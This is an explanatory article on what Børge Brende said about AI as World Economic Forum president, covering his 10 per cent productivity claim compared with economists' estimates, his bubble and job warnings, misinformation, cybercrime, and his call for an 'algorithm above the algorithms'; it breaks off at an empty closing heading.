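# Børge Brende's public statements on AI: productivity, growth, trust and global cooperation

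## Who is Børge Brende, and in what role has he spoken about AI?

Børge Brende (born 1965) is a Norwegian politician and diplomat. From October 2017 to February 2026 he was president of the World Economic Forum (the Forum), the Swiss foundation that holds the yearly Davos meeting of business and political leaders. In that post he repeatedly said that he expected artificial intelligence (AI) to raise productivity and reshape jobs, warned about its misuse, and called for rival powers and companies to agree on rules for it. He has a degree in economics, law and history and is not an AI researcher. He made his known remarks on AI in years when he also spoke for an institution.

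Before that, he was mostly a politician in Norway's Conservative Party. He became environment minister in 2001, moved to the trade and industry ministry in 2004, and left office after the government lost the 2005 election. He led the Norwegian Red Cross from 2009 to 2011, worked at the Forum as a managing director, and then served as foreign minister from 2013 to 2017. As foreign minister, he restored normal relations with China after a six-year freeze and represented Norway as a guarantor of the Colombian peace process. His remarks on AI reflect this background in trade and diplomacy, and are mostly about growth and whether governments can work together.

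### The Forum and its president

Klaus Schwab founded the Forum in 1971 and ran it for decades. It is a non-profit foundation funded mostly by its member companies. Its stated purpose is public-private cooperation, in which governments and companies work on a problem together. When Brende took over as president, it had a yearly budget of 300 million Swiss francs and around 700 employees, according to an interview with Schwab in the World Economic Forum's *Welcoming return for Børge Brende!* (2017). A Board of Trustees sets its strategy. Schwab said about a third of the board came from business, and the rest came either from academia and civil society or from governments and international organisations.

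The same interview describes the president's role at the Forum. At the start, Brende chaired the Managing Board and had overall operational responsibility, while Schwab stayed on full time as executive chairman and kept what he called the "strategic and conceptual lead". Fifteen people had been reporting directly to Schwab, which he thought was bad management. He wanted Brende to coordinate the Forum's activities and strengthen its ties with governments.

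Brende inherited a programme that already included work on AI. Schwab told his interviewer that the Forum had set up a campus in San Francisco to work out principles for new technologies, including blockchain (a shared digital ledger), artificial intelligence, drones and genetic engineering. A team in London was writing AI software for the Forum's own use.

He announced his resignation on 26 February 2026, after outside lawyers reviewed his contacts with the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Forum's co-chairs, André Hoffmann and Larry Fink, said the review found "no additional concerns beyond what has been previously disclosed", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *World Economic Forum head to resign over Epstein ties* (2026).

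Brende is now chief executive of Kvigtinden Advisory. He advises companies and institutions on geopolitics and trade, according to *Børge Brende*, his speaker page for the Doha Forum, a yearly conference in Qatar. The page's description of his work does not include AI.

### Two phrases from Klaus Schwab

Brende's remarks on AI are hard to follow without knowing two phrases he took from Schwab. The older is the "Fourth Industrial Revolution". In *The Intelligent Age*, a World Economic Forum article written ahead of the January 2025 Davos meeting, Schwab says he coined it in 2016. He meant a fusion of physical, digital and biological technologies that would transform industries and societies. His book *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* also came out in 2016 and had sold nearly a million copies by the autumn of 2017.

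Schwab used the 2025 article to introduce a successor, the "Intelligent Age", a period shaped by AI, quantum computing and blockchain. He calls it a societal revolution that goes beyond an industrial one. The change matters for reading Brende because AI, which was one technology among many under the earlier phrase, comes first under the new one. The Forum made "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age" the theme of Davos 2025.

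Brende kept using the old phrase, which dates from 2016, but put AI at the centre of it. In October 2025, nine months after that meeting, he told a Forum gathering in Dubai that the world was in the middle of the Fourth Industrial Revolution. He said it was driven by AI investment, which would pass 500 billion dollars that year. He also projected a 10 per cent gain in global productivity, according to the Philippine newspaper SunStar's report of the speech, *AI investments to exceed $500B globally in 2025* (2025).

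Neither phrase is good evidence of what Brende himself thinks. In his article, Schwab had already warned about displaced workers and misinformation and called for international frameworks to govern AI, and Brende has made much the same points. Repeating the founder's vocabulary is part of a president's job, so Brende's remarks reveal more about his own views when they depart from it.

### From an item in a list to a main subject

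In the spring of 2018, half a year into his presidency, Brende presented AI as one of several new technologies. Brende (2018), in *India’s opportunity and role in shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, opens by listing artificial intelligence, the internet of things (everyday objects connected to the internet), robotics, 3D printing and nanotechnology, and says that their combination is the revolution. He then gives AI two sentences. In the first, he credits Prime Minister Narendra Modi with the idea that AI can reduce poverty, help farmers and make life easier for disabled people. In the second, he says that it has uses from medicine to criminal justice, manufacturing and finance. He gives blockchain and drones about as much space and is, if anything, more specific about them. He says that blockchain could reduce property disputes and corruption, and that drones could raise crop yields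 and reach remote populations.

His recommendations were also general. He wrote that the effect of technology is "not preordained" and that governments should design rules that keep it "human-led and human-centred". He asked this for every technology on the list and had not yet singled out AI, but these recommendations already contain much of his later position on it.

That October he wrote about India again, with a co-author. Brende and Sonmez (2018) discuss machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data, alongside the internet of things and blockchain. In the passage on farming, which Modi's website narendramodi.in reprinted, they call learning algorithms a tremendous opportunity and add that someone must ensure that the algorithms are used ethically and that the people who own the data are fairly rewarded.

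In an article from about 2019, Brende discusses the jobs that machines will take over and the cost of retraining workers for new ones. Although the whole article is about automation, the version published by the Indian news site ThePrint, *We need a reskilling revolution to succeed in the era of Globalisation*, mentions AI only once, in a statistic that women made up 22 per cent of the people working in the field. At that point he wrote about "the technologies of the Fourth Industrial Revolution" as a group and did not treat AI as the cause of the upheaval.

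Over the next three years, AI became, if anything, less prominent in Brende's public statements. In *The world is becoming less stable*, an article for a Davos meeting that a Brussels site reprinted in January 2021, Brende (2021) names technology, climate change and the economy as the three fields where countries must act together. The short summaries on his World Economic Forum author page for 2021 and 2022 cover the pandemic recovery, trade, climate, corruption and the war in Ukraine. They mention digitalisation as a problem for trade policy, but none mentions AI. Each summary is only a line or two long, so they indicate his main subjects but could easily leave out a paragraph on AI.

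In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code) familiar to the public. Brende's articles did not turn to AI immediately. In a *Fortune* article for the January 2024 Davos meeting, Brende (2024) argued that trade had been "a critical engine of prosperity" for thirty years and that "there can be no recovery without a trade recovery". The summaries of his other articles from around 2023 and 2024, on his author page at the World Economic Forum, concern trade, climate finance, middle powers and cooperation between states. One mentions seizing "the opportunity for technological advancement" but doesn't specify a technology.

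The shift is easier to see in his speeches and interviews. At the 2024 Doha Forum, he talked about controlling algorithms. In an email interview around the time the World Economic Forum adopted its new theme, he discussed how the "intelligent age" could help against poverty and humanitarian crises. Devex, a news site on international aid, published the interview as *World Economic Forum president and CEO on development's role in Davos*. In the autumn of 2025, he gave the Dubai speech and then an interview in Berlin, where he cited AI investment as a reason for the world economy's resilience but worried that it might also be a bubble.

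By January 2026 Brende had changed his account of what drives growth. Before Davos, he said the economy was resilient "mainly thanks to the huge investments in artificial intelligence and related technologies", according to an agency story on the Indian site New Kerala, *WEF Chief Warns of Debt, Geopolitics as Key Threats to Global Growth* (2026). A week later, GMT8 Press' *President of the World Economic Forum* (2026) reported him as saying that trade used to be the engine of growth and that new technologies had now taken its place. The site is minor and the report's English reads like a translation, so the exact words are doubtful, but the gist fits the agency story. The claim is striking because Brende is a former trade minister who had given trade that same role two years earlier.

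Judging by his articles and speeches, Brende began to emphasize AI between January 2024 and October 2025, though he may well have mentioned it in passing before. The investment that followed ChatGPT seems to have influenced him more than ChatGPT itself. He cited the same 500 billion dollars of investment in Dubai and Berlin, and he again started from the investment before Davos.

### How far each kind of source shows his own view

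Articles on the Forum's website end with a notice that the views are the author's alone and not the Forum's. The notice carries little weight, since it also appears under the Forum's own announcement of Brende's appointment. In his April 2018 article, Brende announces that the Forum and the Indian government are setting up a technology centre in Mumbai, and he praises Modi's policies several times. He signed the article and can fairly be held to all of it, but he was also writing as the head of an organisation in partnership with the Indian government, so the article's optimism about AI in India is not a detached forecast.

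Prefaces to Forum reports reflect his own views less directly. Brende signed them for publications such as the Global Cooperation Barometer, a yearly index that the Forum produces with the consultancy McKinsey. The findings in such reports come from researchers or from experts who answered a survey. They become Brende's claims when he repeats them in his own name, as he did in the retraining article with figures from the Forum's *Future of Jobs Report*, although others calculated those figures.

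SunStar's report on Brende's speech paraphrases his 10 per cent projection. The report is decent evidence that he made the claim, but much weaker evidence of how he hedged it, or of whether he meant output per hour or a less precise measure.

Press interviews are probably the best source for his own opinions, at least when he answers aloud and the journalist quotes him. In Berlin he told the German news agency dpa that "there may be bubbles developing", in crypto or in AI. This remark deserves more weight than most because the Forum depends on money from companies, including technology firms, and its president had no obvious institutional reason to suggest that investors were overpaying for AI. It is still one remark, however many outlets carried it. The Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah ran it as *New WEF head warns of potential AI, crypto bubbles*, and the Australian site Michael West Media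 as *World Economic Forum head warns of AI, crypto bubbles* (2025), dated 3 November. The Turkish headline calls him the "new" head eight years after he became the Forum's president, which is a reason to rely on the quotations rather than the headlines. The Devex interview is closer to a signed article, because he answered by email and had time to prepare the wording.

Remarks that critics quote need the most care, because a critic picks the sentence that serves the argument and leaves out the rest of the talk. A recording or transcript can confirm that Brende said the words, but readers need the omitted part to understand what he meant.

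### Since he left the Forum

News searches in English turn up no statement by Brende on AI after February 2026. Norwegian-language coverage may hold one.

The most likely occasion was the Doha Forum of 5 and 6 December 2026. His speaker page there gives his new job title, which suggests that he was due to take part, and the organisers listed artificial intelligence and emerging technology among the topics. The first day included a session on governing AI in a divided world. Wang (2026), in *多哈论坛与会代表探讨AI治理国际合作*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, names three speakers at that session: Khaled El-Enany, the head of UNESCO; Deemah AlYahya, the head of the Digital Cooperation Organization; and Wang Huiyao, founder of the Center for China and Globalization, the think tank that co-hosted it. Brende is not among them. The report is short and may not list every speaker, and he may have talked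 about AI in another session, but no account of his doing so has appeared.

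## How much growth did he expect from AI, and what did he say about jobs?

Brende said at least three times between December 2024 and November 2025 that AI could raise productivity by 10 per cent in a decade. Productivity normally means output per hour worked, though he never said which measure he meant.

Brende is first known to have cited a 10% productivity gain from AI at a Doha Forum session on the geopolitics of AI in December 2024. He said generative AI "can increase productivity with 10 percent in the coming decade" and called that "a lot of prosperity", according to The Sociable's *WEF president calls for an algorithm to control other algorithms* (2024). He repeated the figure in Dubai on 15 October 2025. SunStar and the Malaysian newspaper The Sun both reported this, but both relied on the Chinese news agency Xinhua, so they count as one source. In early November he told dpa in Berlin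 that "we could even see productivity gains of 10%" in the coming decade, according to Daily Sabah.

Brende gave the same 10 per cent figure each time but linked it to different technologies. In Doha he attributed it to generative AI. In Dubai he attributed it to AI in general and described the gain as global. In Berlin he gave the figure just after speaking of "new technologies", and went on to predict breakthroughs in medicine, synthetic biology, space and energy. Ten per cent from generative AI alone is a much stronger claim than 10 per cent from all of these together, which suggests that he was repeating a round number from memory, without a particular model in mind.

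He named no source on any of the three occasions. The closest match is an estimate that Fabien Curto Millet, Google's chief economist, mentioned on Radio Davos, a World Economic Forum podcast. Curto Millet said the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had a "positive scenario" in which AI adds 10 per cent to US GDP over the next decade. That estimate is for total US output, and nothing shows that Brende used it.

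### What 10 per cent would amount to

A 10 per cent gain over ten years is about 0.96 per cent a year. How much that matters depends on whether it comes on top of other growth. Suppose output per hour would have grown by 1 per cent a year without AI, or 10.5 per cent over the decade. If AI adds 10 per cent on top of that, output per hour rises by about 21.5 per cent (1.105 × 1.10), and yearly growth almost doubles. If the 10 per cent is all the growth there is, output per hour rises slightly less than it would have without AI.

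His words mostly support the first reading. In Doha, and in Xinhua's paraphrase of his Dubai speech, he described AI as causing the increase. His Berlin sentence is less precise and could describe total growth, but "could even" suggests that he thought the figure was high.

In Dubai he also said he wanted the world economy to return to average growth of 4 per cent a year, up from 3, according to *World Economic Forum chief urges governments to better prepare for next recession* (Reynolds, 2025). On this reading of his claim, an extra 0.96 per cent a year would close nearly all of that gap if hours worked grew as before. He did not make this connection in the reported remarks, and he asked governments for domestic reforms and lower deficits.

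An extra 1 per cent a year is oddly modest beside Brende's other statements about AI, and he seems never to have reconciled them. "We now have systems as smart as our smartest humans", he said in his Dubai opening remarks, according to Dubai Media Office's *Latifa bint Mohammed attends opening of Global Future Councils and Cybersecurity*, and he asked the audience to imagine such systems improving themselves. In January 2026 he cited scientists who argue that AI could compress two decades of research into two or three years, according to Asianet Newsable's *WEF CEO touts AI resilience, warns of global debt before Davos meet* (2026). If either statement is roughly right, an extra 1 per cent looks low. Computers and the internet did about as well, with US output per hour growing by roughly 3 per cent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to Frey's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t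 Match the Computer Revolution* (2026).

### How the claim compares with economists' estimates

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made one of the best-known low estimates of AI's effect on productivity. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over within ten years by the average cost saving, and got a gain of no more than 0.66 per cent over the decade. The gain is in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together, so it is not directly comparable with output per hour. The estimate also relied on early experiments with generative AI, and is now more useful as history than as a forecast.

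Later estimates are higher, but most are still below Brende's. *Chief economists have clear ideas about where AI will boost productivity*, by Grosskurth and Di Battista, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY, put the gain in output per hour at 1.5 to 3 per cent over the next decade. Daco also cited survey research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in which workers reported that generative AI already saved them time equal to about 1.6 per cent of all working hours. If they used that time productively, output per hour would have risen by roughly 1.3 per cent so far. That would already be close to the bottom of EY's ten-year range, so if the survey is right, either much of the saved time produces nothing or EY's lower figure is too low.

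The upper end of the International Monetary Fund's estimate comes closer to Brende's. The Fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI could add between 0.1 and 0.8 per cent to global growth (Letzing and Shine, *We asked leaders at Davos 2026*). If she meant percentage points a year, that would add up to between 1 and 8.3 per cent over a decade.

International analyses cited in the 2026 budget of Norway, Brende's own country, point to nearly the same figure as his. They suggest that AI could raise productivity growth in advanced economies by up to one percentage point, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the National Budget* (Timmermans, 2025). An extra point a year would compound to 10.5 per cent over ten years. Curto Millet cited a higher estimate from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, a 15 per cent rise in US GDP once the whole economy has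 adopted AI.

Brende's estimate was near the optimistic end of the range but within it. But the estimates that match or exceed his are all best cases: "up to" a point a year, a "positive scenario", "full adoption". He used "can" and "could", which is fair for a best case. Xinhua wrote that he "projected" the gain, which makes it sound like a forecast.

The Forum's January 2026 survey of chief economists supports his view that AI will raise productivity, but not the size of the gain he predicted. Grosskurth and Di Battista of the Forum write that respondents expected meaningful gains in the biggest economies within a year or two. They also asked a few chief economists about their own industries. Michael Schwarz of Microsoft said that studies of software developers had found double-digit improvements and, in some cases, a near doubling of output. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so it has a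 commercial interest in such findings. Even if he is right, the gains would be smaller when averaged over a whole economy. A 50 per cent gain in tasks that make up 5 per cent of all work raises the total by about 2.5 per cent. To reach 10 per cent, AI would have to raise output per hour by, for example, a fifth in half of all work.

*How can AI affect monetary policy?* (2026), a speech from Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, argues that AI cannot substantially raise productivity on its own. Gains usually also depend on how firms organise themselves, on workers' skills, and on whether money and people move to the more productive firms. Brende said little about these conditions when he gave his figure, although his general call for domestic reform is consistent with them.

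### What the productivity data show so far

US output per hour in the business sector outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. During the quarter, it grew at a yearly rate of 3.6 per cent, but only 0.3 per cent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The Bureau did not explain the rise in its release, and quarterly productivity figures vary a good deal, so it is unclear whether this is the start of an AI boom.

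Productivity figures that Frey cited in May give reason for caution. Headline productivity grew at a yearly rate of 1.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, but a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder rose just 0.2 per cent over the year. Frey expects AI to do less for productivity than the computer did, because it creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. The adjusted figure predates the strong third quarter of 2026, so it does not show what has happened since.

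These are American figures, but in Dubai Brende was talking about the whole world. In June 2026, the World Bank's *Making AI work* discussed why AI was not yet raising global productivity, even though more than 3 billion people used generative AI every month. The decade Brende mentioned in Doha runs until the end of 2034, so it is too early to call him wrong.

### Investment as the new engine of growth

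Brende's other main figure was $500 billion of AI investment in 2025. In Dubai in mid-October, he gave this as a projection for the whole year. In Berlin less than three weeks later, he said the investment had already happened: "This year has seen $500 billion of investments in AI alone." He did not say where the figure came from, or whether it covered data centres, chips, money for start-ups or all of these.

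His claim about what drives growth also became stronger. In his *Fortune* article of January 2024, Brende wrote that "trade powers productivity" and credited trade with spreading knowledge and better technology. In Dubai in October 2025, he said that new technologies "will be the engine of growth in the decades to come". In January 2026, GMT8 Press reported him as saying that they had already taken over from trade, which he called "still important". He made a milder claim in an interview at Davos that month, saying that trade was expanding more slowly and that investment in technology was emerging as a new engine, according to the summary in Business Today's *Børge Brende WEF President On How Conflict, Cooperation And Growth Coexist* (2026).

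There is some support for this. The World Economic Forum's *Davos 2026*, the description of a session on new sources of growth, put expected trade growth for 2025 at only 0.9 per cent. But it called AI a key driver only in "some economies", a narrower claim than Brende's. Georgieva gave four reasons why the world economy had held up so well: enthusiasm about AI, adaptable companies, trade tensions that did less harm than expected, and decent work by central banks and finance ministries. Brende had put AI investment well ahead of any other cause. Trade and AI are also not necessarily rivals. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, head of the World Trade Organization, told the same Davos meeting that AI could increase trade by 40 per cent by 2040 if countries adopt it fairly equally.

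A more basic problem with using the investment boom as evidence for the 10 per cent claim is that building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for it. Productivity rises only if firms then use the computing power to produce more per hour. In January 2026 Brende was describing the effect of the spending, which could be large even if productivity never rose.

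### The bubble warnings

Brende acknowledged that the money invested in AI might be wasted. An AI bubble usually means a rise in AI investment and share prices beyond what later earnings can justify. "There will always be bubbles", he said in Dubai, days after a fall on Wall Street. In Berlin he raised the possibility of an AI bubble, and on 5 November 2025 he told reporters in São Paulo that the world could "possibly" see three bubbles, in crypto, AI and debt. Griffin (2025) reported the remarks for Reuters in *World Economic Forum chief warns of three possible 'bubbles' in global economy*, amid another sharp fall in technology shares. At Davos in January 2026, he again listed potential AI and crypto bubbles among the main economic risks, according to Business Today's *From War To Debt, Brende Outlines Risks Shaping A Fragile World Order* (2026).

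These warnings were consistent but vague. He gave no date and no measure of how overpriced AI shares were, and in Berlin he also told investors to be patient. His warnings were in line with expert opinion, since the Forum's chief economists broadly expected AI-related share prices in the United States to fall. His practical advice was for governments, and he used the warnings partly to argue that they should put their finances in order. He said in Dubai that many governments had too much debt to fight the next recession, and in São Paulo that governments had not been so heavily indebted since 1945.

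Brende treated AI and debt as separate bubbles, but they may be connected. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said at Davos that debt was not yet the main source of money for AI. Gilles Moëc, chief economist of the insurer AXA, replied in effect that technology companies had paid for their investments out of past profits but were now starting to borrow, though from a very low level. The more they borrow, the more a fall in AI shares would also hurt lenders.

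AI shares did fall in autumn 2026, about a year after the São Paulo remarks, but in the same months the AI chip maker Nvidia reported that its revenue had doubled.

Neither fact shows whether there was a bubble. Share prices can fall and recover, and a forecaster who says bubbles may develop will look right after almost any large drop. Nvidia's revenue shows that demand for its chips was real, but that revenue is its customers' spending, and it is not yet clear whether they will earn it back. Brende's warning was reasonable but too vague for the events of 2026 to prove or refute.

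### From retraining to a white-collar "Rust Belt"

Brende's most detailed statement on jobs is his April 2019 World Economic Forum article on retraining, *We need a reskilling revolution. Here's how to make it happen*. He wrote that new technologies and ways of working would displace 75 million jobs in 20 major economies by 2022 and could create 133 million. At least 54 per cent of all employees would need new skills by then, he wrote, but only 30 per cent of employees at risk of losing their jobs to technology had received training in the past year. The Forum's summary on his author page omits the words "at risk", so the 30 per cent seems to describe all employees.

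According to the article, moving 95 per cent of at-risk American workers into new jobs might cost more than 34 billion dollars. Companies acting alone could profitably retrain about 25 per cent of those workers. If they shared the costs, they could retrain 45 per cent, and with government help as many as 77 per cent, because governments would recover some of the money through higher taxes and lower unemployment benefits. These figures support the Forum's usual case for public-private cooperation. Brende also expected women to bear more of the losses, since they held many of the jobs that machines were likely to replace. The forecasts for 2022 are hard to test because the pandemic disrupted labour markets.

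By 2025 his focus had moved from retraining in general to office jobs. In Dubai he said that AI would inevitably disrupt jobs within a few years, but that with ingenuity and cooperation between governments, "we will figure out completely new things to do". Three weeks later in São Paulo he was gloomier, saying that in the worst case there would be a "Rust Belt" in big cities with many back offices, where AI could more easily replace white-collar workers. The original Rust Belt is the American industrial region that declined when its factories closed. He pointed to recent job cuts at Amazon and Nestlé, though a company's announcement of cuts does not show that AI caused them.

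The comparison is still useful because it concerns places as well as people. When a city's main employers cut jobs at the same time, shops and landlords lose income too, and new work may appear elsewhere. National figures can look healthy throughout. Brende's reported remarks in São Paulo include no plan for such cities and do not mention the 2019 retraining scheme.

Evidence of AI's effect on employment is mixed, and it is clearer for young workers than for whole cities. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records in the August 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work since generative AI spread. Older workers in the same jobs had not seen this decline. Nela Richardson, chief economist of the payroll company ADP, said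 at Davos that AI can now do many of the tasks that people do at 22.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much less in Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded hours. Georgieva was more hopeful still, citing IMF research in which a 1 per cent increase in higher-skilled workers went with a 1.3 per cent increase in total employment, because better-paid people spend more in places such as restaurants. The World Economic Forum's description of *Preventing Jobless Growth* (2026), a Davos session on AI and work, mentions warnings that up to 92 million jobs could vanish by 2030. None of these findings shows Brende's worst case happening, but they don't rule it out, since studies of the first few years can miss a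 later shock.

On who gains, Brende pointed to productivity itself. In São Paulo he said it was the only way to increase prosperity over time, and "then you can pay people better salaries". In the Danish study, workers reported saving about 3 per cent of their time with chatbots, but little of that reached their pay, which suggests that productivity gains are far from certain to raise salaries. In Berlin Brende did say that "we will also need to make sure" that the benefits "trickle down", but he did not say who should do this, or whether he meant through taxes, wages, training or something else. The economist Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate who also expects AI to speed up both job losses and job creation, was more specific in Brussels in November 2026. He praised Denmark for combining flexible employment with strong support for the unemployed, according to BriefTea's *Nobel economist Aghion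 says AI can grow Europe's economy*.

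## What dangers did he see in AI, and how did he think it should be controlled?

Apart from lost jobs and a possible bubble, Brende mostly saw danger in what people might do with AI. He spoke of misinformation in early 2024, cybercrime in December 2024 and October 2025, and autonomous weapons in January 2026. His most unusual idea for controlling AI was an "algorithm above the algorithms", which came up in a panel discussion in Doha and which he seems never to have explained.

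### Misinformation and trust

The theme of Davos in January 2024 was "Rebuilding Trust". In CorD Magazine's *We Can Still Create Miracles*, Brende said trust had declined because many people did not see what they gained from global cooperation. His example was the Covid-19 vaccines. One had 280 components from 19 countries, yet in the first year rich countries vaccinated 75 to 80 per cent of their people and poor countries less than 10 per cent. Brende discussed AI in interviews around the Davos meeting, but he did not blame it for the loss of trust.

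In the same interview, Brende said AI could make misinformation worse by both creating and spreading it. Three billion people in about 40 countries were expected to vote that year. He added that the same tools could help to detect "corrupt and disruptive behaviour". As a response, he pointed to the Forum's Global Coalition for Digital Safety, which had published a toolkit for identifying online threats.

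He used stronger words before the meeting, telling Economy Middle East that AI carried "grave risks". He cited António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who had warned the Security Council that AI without proper governance could do damage "on an unimaginable scale". Brende again pointed to the Forum's AI Governance Alliance, in which governments, companies, academics and civil society groups draw up guidelines for the ethical use of AI. These guidelines are not binding, so they were a modest response to the danger Guterres described.

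### What the Global Risks Report measured

Brende told CorD that misinformation was the "number one concern" for the next two years among people who had answered a Forum survey. He described the finding accurately, but people often repeated it without mentioning the survey.

Misinformation and disinformation ranked as the most severe risk for the next two years in a World Economic Forum survey, ahead of extreme weather and societal polarisation, while environmental risks dominated the ten-year list, as the sustainability think tank IISD reported. The Forum surveyed people in its business, government, academic and civil society network between 4 September and 9 October 2023. According to its *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), it received 1,852 responses and kept 1,490 after removing, for example, duplicates and forms filled in within two minutes. Of these respondents, 1,312 rated the severity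 of at least one risk. They scored 34 risks from 1 to 7 for each period, and the Forum took simple averages.

These averages show how severe respondents thought the effects would be, not how likely they were. The respondents were the Forum's contacts, not a random sample of experts. The item also covered all false information, whether or not AI had produced it. A separate question listed "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" among 20 possible crises for 2024. About 53 per cent of respondents chose it, second to extreme weather.

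Comparisons with earlier years are also unreliable, because for the 2024 edition the Forum added seven risks, dropped the ones about failures of governance and climate policy, and moved misinformation from the "societal" to the "technological" category. The ranking is decent evidence that people around the Forum were worried, but it provides little evidence about whether they were right.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), based on a survey of over 900 experts, again ranked misinformation as the top risk over the next two years. In the 2026 edition it fell to second, behind "geoeconomic confrontation", meaning the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rivals. The 2026 respondents ranked the "adverse outcomes" of AI, a separate risk, 30th over two years but fifth over ten, so they expected most of AI's other harms to arrive later.

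The 2024 elections supported the fear less than many people had expected. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 cases of AI-made political content from elections around the world that year. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and argued that people could have made much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. Still, days after Davos, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. In June 2025 OpenAI described covert campaigns that had used ChatGPT, some of them linked to China, Russia and Iran, and said that most had reached few real people. But OpenAI was reporting on its own product and could only describe the campaigns it had caught.

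Such studies are also poor at measuring a slower harm, in which people stop believing genuine recordings because they know fakes are easy to make. Brende's theme of trust would apply more to this harm than to a single faked call, though he did not make that argument himself. The models have also improved a great deal since 2024.

### Cybercrime and weapons

Brende gave two figures for cybercrime losses that are hard to reconcile. In Doha in December 2024, he said that 10 trillion dollars "can be lost annually" by 2025. In Dubai in October 2025, according to The Sun, he put the losses at 2 to 3 trillion dollars a year, or nearly 3 per cent of world GDP. By that measure, 10 trillion dollars would be almost a tenth of world GDP.

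He named no source for either figure in the reported remarks. The higher one resembles a widely quoted forecast by the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures, which predicted in 2020 that cybercrime would cost 10.5 trillion dollars a year by 2025. The firm counts lost productivity and damaged reputations as well as stolen money, so a narrower definition behind the lower figure could explain part of the gap. It is unclear where the lower figure comes from. Neither figure shows how much AI contributes to cybercrime.

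In Dubai, he proposed much the same remedy as in 2024. He said rules must keep up with technology and that the Forum was working with partners on guidelines for "responsible digital transformation".

Brende discussed AI weapons in an interview with the Indian broadcaster NDTV, published on 18 January 2026, just before that year's Davos meeting. The date comes from NDTV's list of stories about him, *World Economic Forum President Borge Brende*. He began with the benefits, saying medical research that could have taken 25 years might now take five. He then said "you can use it for bad purposes", giving the example of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. He called this "a scary picture", according to NDTV's *India Can Add 20% To Global Growth This Year*. In the published remarks, he did not propose a ban or a treaty, and he said consensus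 on any rules had become harder to reach.

The caption of an undated NDTV clip, *AI Can Transform Humanity, But Misuse Is the Real Threat*, gives a broader version of the warning, saying that misuse ranges "from disinformation to lethal weapons". The clip is apparently from the same interview. The phrase is the broadcaster's summary, so it is weaker evidence of his views than the quotation about autonomous weapons.

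Brende never put AI misuse near the top of his lists of dangers. In June 2025 he named new wars, trade wars and debt as the three main structural threats to growth (Zarabi, 2025, *Global Risks Ahead*). At the opening of Davos 2026 he put conflict between states and geopolitical tension first (NDTV, *Leaders Must Find Path Forward On Europe-US Ties, Says WEF President*). The same week, he included AI in his list of the biggest risks for Business Today, but as a possible bubble.

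### The Doha session of December 2024

Brende made his remark about an "algorithm above the algorithms" on 8 December 2024, during a 45-minute panel called "The Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence". The Doha Forum (2024) programme describes the panel as a discussion of data centres, energy and investment, and does not mention supervising AI systems. The other panellists were Jared Cohen of Goldman Sachs and Deemah AlYahya of the Digital Cooperation Organization, and Julia Chatterley of CNN was also on stage.

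During the discussion, Cohen said American data centres had needed about 17 gigawatts of electricity the year before and would need another 35 to 60 by 2027. Brende hoped renewables would supply the power, with hydro, nuclear or gas as backup, according to The Sociable's *US has enough natural gas to power AI*.

Brende began his case for controlling AI with the rivalry between the United States and China, saying both knew that "the future superpower is GenAI". He said AI could bring prosperity, but he wanted people to be "on top of the algorithms" rather than underneath them. "I think we need an agreement on the algorithm above the algorithms", he said, perhaps one "that can control that the algorithms do work in the interest of humankind".

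He also compared AI with nuclear weapons. AI "can be so much for good, something that nuclear weapons have never been", he said, but "we have to make sure we don't lose the baby with the bathwater". The proverb is a little garbled, but he probably meant that limiting the harm should not destroy the benefits. If so, the comparison also shows why AI is harder to control. Rules for AI must separate good uses from bad ones, whereas countries can agree to have fewer warheads without giving up anything useful to hospitals or businesses.

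These quotations come from The Sociable, whose editor is hostile to the Forum and writes of "unelected globalists". The site's headline had Brende calling for "an algorithm to control other algorithms", omitting his "maybe" and the word "agreement". HackerNoon's *WEF President Advocates for a Supervisory Algorithm to Guide AI* (2024), a repost of the article, includes links to clips and a YouTube video, so readers can check the wording.

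The Qatar News Agency's account, in The Peninsula's *Experts at Doha Forum call for turning AI into tool* (2024), omits the algorithm remark. It attributes the 10 trillion dollar figure to Cohen and the claim that only 20 per cent of Africans have internet access to AlYahya, whereas The Sociable quotes Brende directly on both. The agency may well have mixed up the speakers, because it also attributes to Cohen a call for the United States and China to act together against cybercrime, which Brende makes in The Sociable's quotation. However, several panellists may have used the same figures.

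A later remark by Brende also supports The Sociable's transcript. The transcript has him using the odd phrase "superpowers without super powers", and according to Bach (2025), he said nearly the same of the United States in Lausanne ten months later. The African figure was too low, whoever gave it. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 38 per cent of Africans were online in 2024.

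Brende's first language may explain some of the confusion about what he wanted. "Control that" is not idiomatic English, but the Norwegian *kontrollere at* means to check that something is the case. He may have meant an algorithm that checks the others rather than one that commands them.

### An agreement or a program?

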